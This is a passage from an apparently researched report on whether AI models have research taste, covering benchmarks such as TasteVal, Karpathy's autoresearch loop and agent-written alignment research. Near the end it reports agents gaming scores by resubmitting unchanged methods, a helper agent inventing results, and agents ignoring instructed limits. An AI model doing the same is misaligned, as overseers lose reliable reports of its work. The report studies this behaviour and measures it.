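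All of these labels come from models, and two of the three judges were also among the models Kanke was testing. The judges had access to the experiments' results and tended to favor experiments that had passed their thresholds. No human researchers did the same task, so the study can't show whether 38% is a poor score. The agents also had information that every experiment would run regardless of their rankings, which may have made the rankings less careful.

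### Citations and expert opinion as measures of taste

These tests all require someone to run experiments. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project posted online, used citations instead. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each had gathered citations, then showed models two ideas at a time and asked which was the better project or, in other versions of the prompt, which would gather citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking only when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

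The researchers conclude that these models, which newer ones have since replaced, did not have superhuman taste. But no human researchers took the test, and they might have done just as badly, so even this modest conclusion is hard to support. The researchers call citations a flawed measure, because authors' reputation and access to computing power may affect citation counts. They also included only papers with at least 20 citations, which left out most of the ideas a researcher with good taste would have avoided.

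In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard. They collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, let the researchers discuss their disagreements, and kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. They estimate that human researchers agree with these judgements 77% of the time, whereas Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. This test comes closest to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, since it measures whether a model shares a community's standards. But a community can be wrong. The majority opinion of Wen and colleagues' experts was no better than chance at predicting which ideas had worked.

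Benchmark results don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they miss part of what researchers mean by taste. A researcher may sensibly run an experiment she expects to fail if success would change the direction of a whole project, and skip one she is sure will succeed, because she would learn nothing from it. An accurate forecaster can therefore still choose experiments badly. The agents in Kanke's study seemed to favor experiments that were likely to succeed, since their top choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and their last choices only 29%. To test whether a model chooses well, researchers have to give it a limited budget and let it decide what to run after seeing each result, as the TasteVal benchmark does.

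## TasteVal: models and human experts choosing experiments under the same budget

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same research problems, the same amount of computing time and the same assistant to write the code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. The model's weights stayed frozen during every run, while the experts could learn from their experiments in the ordinary way.

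### How a run works

TasteVal has eight tasks, including choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and keep them private so that no model can find solutions in its training data. They published one similar task that is not in the benchmark. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens from about five billion of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text in those languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

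The model under test plays the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results but can't write or run code. In the example task, the Researcher might ask for an equal share of each language, with the Zulu text repeated to fill its share. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the numbers without explaining them or suggesting what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it doesn't know whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. A monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

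The Researcher can search the internet, watch training curves as they develop and cancel an experiment that looks hopeless. It runs one experiment at a time on a single H100, a type of Nvidia GPU. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Only hours when the GPU is working count towards the 40, so reading and thinking don't use up the GPU budget. The Researcher sees how each submission scores on one set of data, but its final result is the score on another set that it never sees. A Researcher that mistakes a lucky score for progress will therefore probably get a worse final result.

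The 24 human experts had experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the literature before starting. The experts had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each of the 20 models attempted every task six times.

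### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn define a Researcher's skill as how efficiently it uses computing time. If the expert needs all 40 GPU hours to reach her final score and a model reaches that score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2x. If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers from different tasks with a geometric mean, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average out to 1x.

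The performance multiplier compares only final scores, regardless of time. Scores are scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. If the model in the example continues after 20 hours and finishes with a score of 1.5, its performance multiplier is 1.5x.

Comparing models directly with the experts doesn't work well when the models are far weaker or stronger than the experts. For example, a model that beats the experts' best score gets credit only for how early it did so. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results into expert units. The figure for Opus 5.5 depends partly on an estimate of how Opus 5 compares with the experts.

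### Results

The table gives the results for the experts and nine of the models, with 95% confidence intervals for the compute multiplier.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
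| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may be better than the experts, but their intervals also allow for somewhat worse performance. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so their figures come from seven. Scoring everyone on the same seven tasks gives almost the same results, with Opus 5.5 at 2.25x.

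The intervals are wide mostly because the tasks differ so much. A model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a model can average above 1 without beating the experts on every task. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend across models more than any single model's figure.

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change of pace.

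### Why the two measures grew at different speeds

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5 the performance multiplier rose by 63%, while the compute multiplier rose about eightfold. The two can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 0.70 of her final score after 11 hours, 0.95 after 30 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that ends at 0.70 gets a compute multiplier of about 0.28x, and one that ends at 0.95 gets 0.75x. The second model's score is about a third higher, but its compute multiplier is nearly three times as high, because the expert needed another 19 hours to get from 0.70 to 0.95.

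Steady progress in final scores can therefore make the compute multiplier grow faster as models approach the experts. This probably explains some of the change in trend in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the change nearly always remained when they varied their analysis, but they mostly varied how they compared the models or fitted the trend, which doesn't rule out this explanation.

The compute multiplier of 2.3x is more useful to a laboratory that has more ideas than GPUs. The 14% lead better describes Opus 5.5's advantage for someone who wants the best possible result and can wait 40 hours for it.

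### How the experts and models worked

The experts proposed about twice as many experiments as Opus 5.5 did and typically changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each experiment and seldom cancelled one unless the code had a bug.

The strongest experts also began by measuring how much the score varied between runs, and later discarded any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, although the advice to do so is easy to find, for instance in Google's tuning playbook. Its training data very likely included such advice many times, so the model failed to use know-how that was available in text.

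The leading models have become better at using the whole budget. Older ones such as o1 often kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. Fable 5.1 improved its chosen submission after the 30th hour in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

To see whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined several published methods, and a few made structural changes to a published method. None contained an entirely new component, and a search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, didn't find one either. The experts' final submissions also contained nothing entirely new. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed a recipe, and 8% changed a method. A 40-hour run therefore mostly rewards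 knowing the literature and combining published methods sensibly, which should suit a language model.

### Hiding the score and thinking for longer

In the main test, the Researcher gets a quick and reliable score for every submission. Original research rarely offers one, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knows that a hidden score exists but not how it works. On these versions, Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the final score poorly.

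With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had seen their scores, and no expert has yet done these versions of the tasks. But the experiment suggests that a good part of the models' success depends on reliable feedback. Deciding what to measure is a large part of what an experienced researcher knows.

Another experiment varied how much Opus 5 thought. Its multiplier was 0.58x at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.97x at the middle one and 1.29x at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment's results, unless the experiment finished first. This version was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary one, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. It often wrote a numerical prediction before an experiment and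 listed the results that would make it stop early. Karpathy's 2019 recipe also recommends predicting results in advance. The weights were the same at every setting, so the gains came from better use of what the model already knew, or from reading more, since it also searched the literature more widely.

### Forecasting the next result

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs. Each model read the task, the description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores. The test resembles the one-shot forecasting studies, except that the experiments come from an actual sequence of decisions.

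They divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in the run. If the scores so far were 0.50, 0.54 and 0.52, the average change is 0.03. A forecast of 0.55 for an experiment that scores 0.53 is wrong by 0.02, which gives a scaled error of 0.67. Always forecasting the previous score gave an average scaled error of 0.61. To estimate the lowest possible error, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds, and found that even a perfect forecaster would average an estimated 0.21 or more.

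Models have now closed about half the gap between these two figures. Their average error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on the current trend they would close 90% of the gap in about October 2030. Better forecasting should help a Researcher skip experiments with predictable results. But forecasting has improved slowly while the compute multiplier has risen very quickly, so better forecasting is unlikely to explain most of that rise.

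### How good a standard the experts set

Each task had only three experts on average, and their results varied a lot. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 covers differences between tasks and between the model's own runs, but it treats the experts' results as fixed, so it leaves out how much the multiplier could have changed if Jaffe and Sherburn had hired 24 other people. However, the experts' best attempt on each task is a demanding standard for a model's typical run.

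The set-up may also have held the experts back. Researchers normally read their own code and check the raw output when something seems wrong, but here they could do neither. They could ask another model about the Coder's progress, and all 24 did, with a median of 28 questions per run. The models used this option in 69% of their runs, with a median of four questions. The monitor also rejected 5.6 of the experts' descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 of Opus 5.5's.

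Jaffe and Sherburn don't take the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up hurt the experts, because a rejected experiment uses no GPU time. The experts also got fewer rejections as their runs went on. To check whether separating the two roles hurt the models, they let Opus 4.8 do everything itself, and it scored 0.80x, compared with 0.84x when the roles were separate. They made this check only with a model, and a person who relies on a feel for raw results might lose more from the separation.

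An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the GPU, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. A laboratory could therefore run the model about 30 times for the price of one expert attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn note that models might do better still if they could spend as much as the experts did.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because publishing the tasks would spoil them for future models.

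### What the win says about unwritten know-how

Many of the experts came from organisations that presumably have a lot of unpublished know-how. Opus 5.5 had no experience working there, but on average it matched or beat the experts. This suggests that either it had equivalent knowledge or the tasks didn't require what only the experts knew.

The tasks explain part of this. They run on one GPU, and scoring typically takes under ten minutes. Know-how about very large training runs, which is probably what frontier laboratories guard most closely, would have been of little use. Instinct also matters less when feedback is quick, because a Researcher who is unsure which of two settings is better can try both, which the OPT team could not do with a two-month run. The Coder also supplied small implementation details, like those in OpenAI's PPO code, to both the experts and the models.

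The result also doesn't show that public text was enough, because Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 on its own research records or given it practice on similar problems. Jaffe and Sherburn say only that laboratories may not yet be training models directly for this skill.

The tasks also specify the problem in advance. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, the post that introduced TastyBench, distinguishes strategic taste, or choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, or choosing how to approach it. TasteVal tests only tactical taste. The evidence on strategic taste is less favourable to models, since Claude Fable 5 did worse than experienced safety researchers in the test by Baig and colleagues.

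Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, and its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes that the ability to choose problems, which they did not measure, improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments.

### Lee's argument about frozen weights

In May 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that a frozen model lacks something scientists depend on. He had pasted part of one of his unpublished 2012 essays into ChatGPT. After nine paragraphs it named him as the author, but it could not point to any particular feature that gave him away. Much like Budding, Lee concludes that models, like people, have implicit knowledge they can't explain, and he doesn't dispute that this knowledge is useful.

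Lee objects that models form new implicit knowledge mainly in training, whereas people's brains keep finding patterns and forming hunches as they work. ChatGPT could recognise him because his published articles were well represented in its training data. Once its weights are frozen, a model is much less able to learn a new writer's style, and Lee thinks the same applies to patterns in experimental results. He writes that agents based on today's models have "no reliable or scalable way to build implicit knowledge" from what they see while working.

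Agents make up for this by taking notes. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it periodically deletes or summarises older material, and the agent saves what it will need later in files. Lee compares this to an office that gets a different temporary worker every week. Each one arrives with good general training, reads the previous worker's notes, and spends the last few hours of the week writing notes for the next. Anything a worker sensed about the job but could not put into words is lost.

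Some commenters on the article at Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, doubted that people differ so much from models. One argued that an agent can keep notes while it works and that its developers can later retrain it on everything it has accumulated. Another came closer to Lee's view, arguing that a model can do a user's own task only as well as the user's written instructions allow, unless the next model is trained on that task. In a reply that appears to be his, Lee says his claim is hard to test because he would need a large collection of unpublished articles by various writers.

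TasteVal provides a partial test. The tasks were new to Opus 5.5, its weights did not change, and it had to draw conclusions from about two dozen experiments. It still used its GPU time better than people whose brains could learn from every result. Limited memory doesn't seem to have mattered much either. Jaffe and Sherburn restricted the models to 200,000 tokens at a time, and in early trials, models that could handle far more did no better without this limit. So over 40 GPU hours, a model can apparently manage with what it learned in training and what it can keep in its context or notes.

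This is weaker evidence against Lee than it looks, because the experts didn't have long to learn either. They worked for a median of 67 hours, so most of the judgement they used must have come from years of earlier work. TasteVal therefore mainly compares what the experts and the models knew at the start, whereas Lee's argument is about how that knowledge grows. Opus 5.5 knew no more when it began its sixth attempt at a task than when it began its first, but a person who had tried a problem five times would probably understand it much better.

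A fairer test of his claim would give models and experts a series of related tasks, say ten over several months, and let the models keep notes from one task to the next. If the experts improved more than the models between the first task and the last, and reading the experts' notes did not help the models catch up, Lee would have good evidence that people learn something from experiments that notes cannot convey.

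## Agents doing research: an overnight tuning run and two open-ended projects

TasteVal's Researchers knew what to improve and got a score for every attempt. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy gave an agent a similarly well-defined task, and it improved a training program he had spent months tuning by hand. A few months later, a group based mainly at Princeton gave agents two research questions that had no score to improve. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had supplied the questions rejected both resulting papers.

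### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small public program for training language models about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He told the podcast No Priors that he had two decades of experience with this kind of tuning and thought the program was already in good shape. He then handed it to an agent in a set-up he called autoresearch, which works as follows:

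1. The agent reads a page of instructions in plain English, in which Karpathy says what kinds of ideas to try and what to leave alone.
2. It edits the training code, which has only 630 lines.
3. It trains a small model for five minutes and measures the loss on text that the model has not trained on.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
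5. It goes back to step 2 without asking anyone.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then made the same 20 changes to a model with twice as many layers, and it trained about 11% faster. The blogger adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

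According to the log of one 10.5-hour session, the largest gain came from halving the batch size, which gives the model more updates in its five minutes of training. The agent also changed the number of layers and found that Karpathy had forgotten to apply weight decay to the value embeddings, an extra table of numbers for each token that feeds into the attention layers. Weight decay is a standard step that pulls weights slightly towards zero at each update so that they don't grow too large. He also told No Priors that he had not tuned Adam's "betas" well enough. These two settings control how quickly earlier gradients lose their influence on the updates.

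Karpathy knew about weight decay and the betas, so the agent did not have know-how that he lacked. He had overlooked one table among many and stopped tuning too early. Tuning is difficult partly because settings interact. Suppose the loss is 1.00, rises to 1.01 if he changes only the batch, rises to 1.02 if he changes only the learning rate, and falls to 0.97 if he changes both. A person or an agent testing one change at a time will reject both, but the agent can try many more combinations.

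### Cheap search in place of instinct

Only about one experiment in 35 produced a useful change. A researcher who was right that rarely would not have much of a tuning instinct, but here each wrong guess took only five minutes on one GPU. Instinct is valuable because it reduces the number of experiments a person has to run, so it matters less when each experiment takes little time and compute. Meta's training run for OPT-175B took two months, and 35 runs of that length, one after another, would take almost six years.

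Karpathy expects the frontier laboratories to get around this by having many agents tune small models, then testing the best ideas on larger and larger ones. His own result gives this approach a little support, since the gains carried over to the larger model. That also makes it unlikely that the 20 changes helped mostly by luck, which is a danger when an agent compares 700 versions on the same text. But both of his models were tiny by frontier standards, and Meta's team found that many improvements to small models did not work on large ones.

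Some readers on the forum Hacker News thought the agent was a needlessly complicated way to tune settings. One argued that Bayesian optimisation, an older method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to test next, would have found the vast majority of the changes faster. Another worried that five-minute runs favour settings that learn quickly at first and do worse later. Karpathy replied with an example from a second round, in which he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project. The agent came back with new settings and new network code, which Bayesian optimisation could not have written, and the training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. But the agent had mostly tuned settings until Karpathy told it where to look, as a supervisor might do for a student.

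Karpathy thinks agents can take over any problem whose results are reasonably easy to measure. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he also thinks researchers at the large laboratories trust their intuition too much. His experience is only one case, but it is consistent with the poor forecasts made by Wen and colleagues' 25 experts. He expects less progress where results are hard to measure, saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

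### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. The team behind each paper wrote down its question without hinting at the answer, and an agent tried to answer it. A researcher from the team then reviewed the result as if for the conference. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in detail.

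One question was whether the traits that make up a language model's personality can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, such as patient records, without training on the specific table. Its predictions get worse without warning when new rows differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the differences were harmless. The design had to use something specific to how such models work.

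Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. It had GPU time, full internet access and $3,000 for its own use of the model. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions. Of the eleven who commented on likely mishaps, nine expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The agents repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although the researchers had to patch one bug in the software that ran them. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. One agent also found that training a model on the style of harmful advice, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more generally, a result its reviewer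 thought worth knowing.

### Why both papers failed

The reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the first, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, without a principled reason. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting those words. A model trained on cheerful text will use more words like "wonderful", but this doesn't show that anything deeper has changed.

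In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a huge leap". He also found that the alarm the paper recommended instead was very close to published methods.

Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded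 each one.

The experiment shows how much a measurable score matters. The same model came close to the best human experts on TasteVal, where the benchmark's designers had chosen the problem and the measure of success. Both agents went wrong in making those choices on the NeurIPS questions.

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see whether another model would do better in software built for it. The agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen method properly or write the paper. The result again contained no new contribution. The agent did find a real dataset in which the new rows differed from the old ones, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial differences. Because two companies' models failed in similar ways, a fault in one company's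 training or software is a less likely explanation.

The evidence is still thin. The study covered only two questions. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in a different way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them have publicly argued against the idea of imminent runaway AI progress, and they have released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can judge. The models they tested are no longer the strongest available. They plan to test newer ones, but they couldn't use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in AI research.

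### Automated alignment researchers against 28 people

An Anthropic study from August 2026 had a much more favourable result on problems that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattering the user and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Public benchmarks already measure all ten.

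Five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. They posted their results and code to a shared forum. Each method was scored by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each of several benchmarks, combined with a geometric mean. For example, a method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 on one benchmark and from 0.5 to 0.6 on another closes half of the first gap and a fifth of the second. Its combined score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.32. If either benchmark had not improved, the score would have been zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

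For comparison, 28 people spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on one of the behaviours. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it.

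Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. This probably reflects the fact that these were first attempts as much as the ability of the people who made them. Karpathy's agent also failed most of the time. A fairer test would give the researchers the same 48 hours and let them run experiments, as TasteVal did.

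Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with one as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This suggests that, at least for these much-studied problems, the researchers had no good directions that were missing from the literature. Most of the agents' methods also came from the literature. On flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, which builds on a 2023 paper. Removing the shared literature survey cut the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the forum cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each of these figures comes from a single run. Much of the agents' performance therefore seems to have come from written knowledge, some of it written by other agents in the previous few hours.

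Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 a task closer to a laboratory's own work: writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent had optimised for that audit, so the model may be worse in ways the audit doesn't measure. Still, 2,400 simple examples were enough to bring a large model at a frontier laboratory close to the laboratory's own result.

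### Missing know-how and other failures

An agent can fail because it lacks know-how that an experienced researcher has, or because it ignores what it knows, gives up too early or cheats. One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the agent already had the information it needed.

By this test, many of the failures in the two NeurIPS projects had little to do with tacit knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues had given the agents a page limit, which both papers exceeded, and a minimum time for exploration, which the agents acknowledged early on and later ignored. One agent never used its credit for the best reviewing tool. Better memory over a long project would probably fix much of this, because the agents' software can lose instructions when it summarises older text.

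The agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check it at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in the few hours a person needs for one careful revision. If this is right, the agents have learned plenty from text about planning a project, but that knowledge is about how people work and misleads the agents.

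Cheating was rare. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to deceive the reviewers, and the agents dropped attractive claims when later experiments contradicted them. On five occasions a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught every case. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, though their monitor may have missed others. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so it understood random variation. The strongest TasteVal experts had used the same knowledge to discard improvements that might be luck.

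Unwritten know-how does seem to matter in the smaller group of failures that remain. Africa's paper touched on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes it misbehave more widely. The agent could not produce the effect and built its paper around other results. Africa blamed the agent's small, home-made datasets and remarked that such effects "are finicky to elicit by default". Someone who has tried to produce them knows that a first failure means very little. This is relational tacit knowledge, which Africa wrote down in half a sentence. Nguyen similarly wrote that, in his experience, the signals the TabPFN agent tried don't work. The agent had to find that out by experiment, but this took only a few hours, and knowing it in advance would not have told the agent what to try next.

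The reviewers mainly complained about standards, such as how many datasets a claim needs and which results would interest other researchers. Collins would call knowledge of these standards collective knowledge. Yet the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, including that six failed signals do not prove that none can work. The agents received these objections in writing, mixed in with minor ones, and treated them all alike. Unlike Polanyi's witness, who knew a face but could not describe it, the agents had a good description of what was wrong with their papers but could not act on it. The AI reviewers may not have had good judgement either. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it might have rejected a good paper too.

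A person who kept getting rejections would probably have started again. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why the agents didn't. Their suggestions are a lack of creativity, poor reasoning and an inability to let go of a first conclusion. They also point to an experiment by Epoch AI in which Opus 4.8 and two other models played a complicated board game 30 times. The models could keep notes on what they had learned, but they didn't get any better. This fits Timothy B. Lee's argument that a frozen model learns little from experience even when it takes notes, although one board game is a narrow test.

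### How laboratories describe the human share

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research their models do, nearly all of them self-reported. OpenAI said at a launch in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page safety report does not mention this.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a common scale for such claims. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, but its entry for computer researchers is far too vague to track automation. Epoch AI therefore listed more than 60 tasks at a frontier laboratory, in six categories. One group of tasks is monitoring training runs, which includes spotting and fixing problems, as the OPT engineers did. The list separates out decisions that depend on taste, such as whether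 to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and calls these ratings "quite subjective".

Anthropic adopted the scale for its own index, published in September 2026. The middle column of the table summarises Epoch AI's definitions, and the last column gives Anthropic's figures for August, as reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

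| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | Over 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, or help with parts of the task | Under 10% |

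In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of Claude's involvement. Claude was therefore judging its own contribution, and an outside evaluator might have drawn the line between "collaborates" and "leads" elsewhere. The same bias would affect both the February and August figures, though, so the rise is probably more reliable than the 26%. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly.

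Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* notes that OpenAI also described its progress in early September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The percentage doesn't show what those people contributed. Restarting a stuck program and noticing that the agent is answering the wrong question are both interventions, but only the second draws on research judgement.

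Neither company's headline figure shows whether its models had learned from its private records, or how much of the work is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on questions like the two they chose, and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it consists of improving known scores, Claude's share could keep rising quickly even if agents still could not have written either of the two papers.
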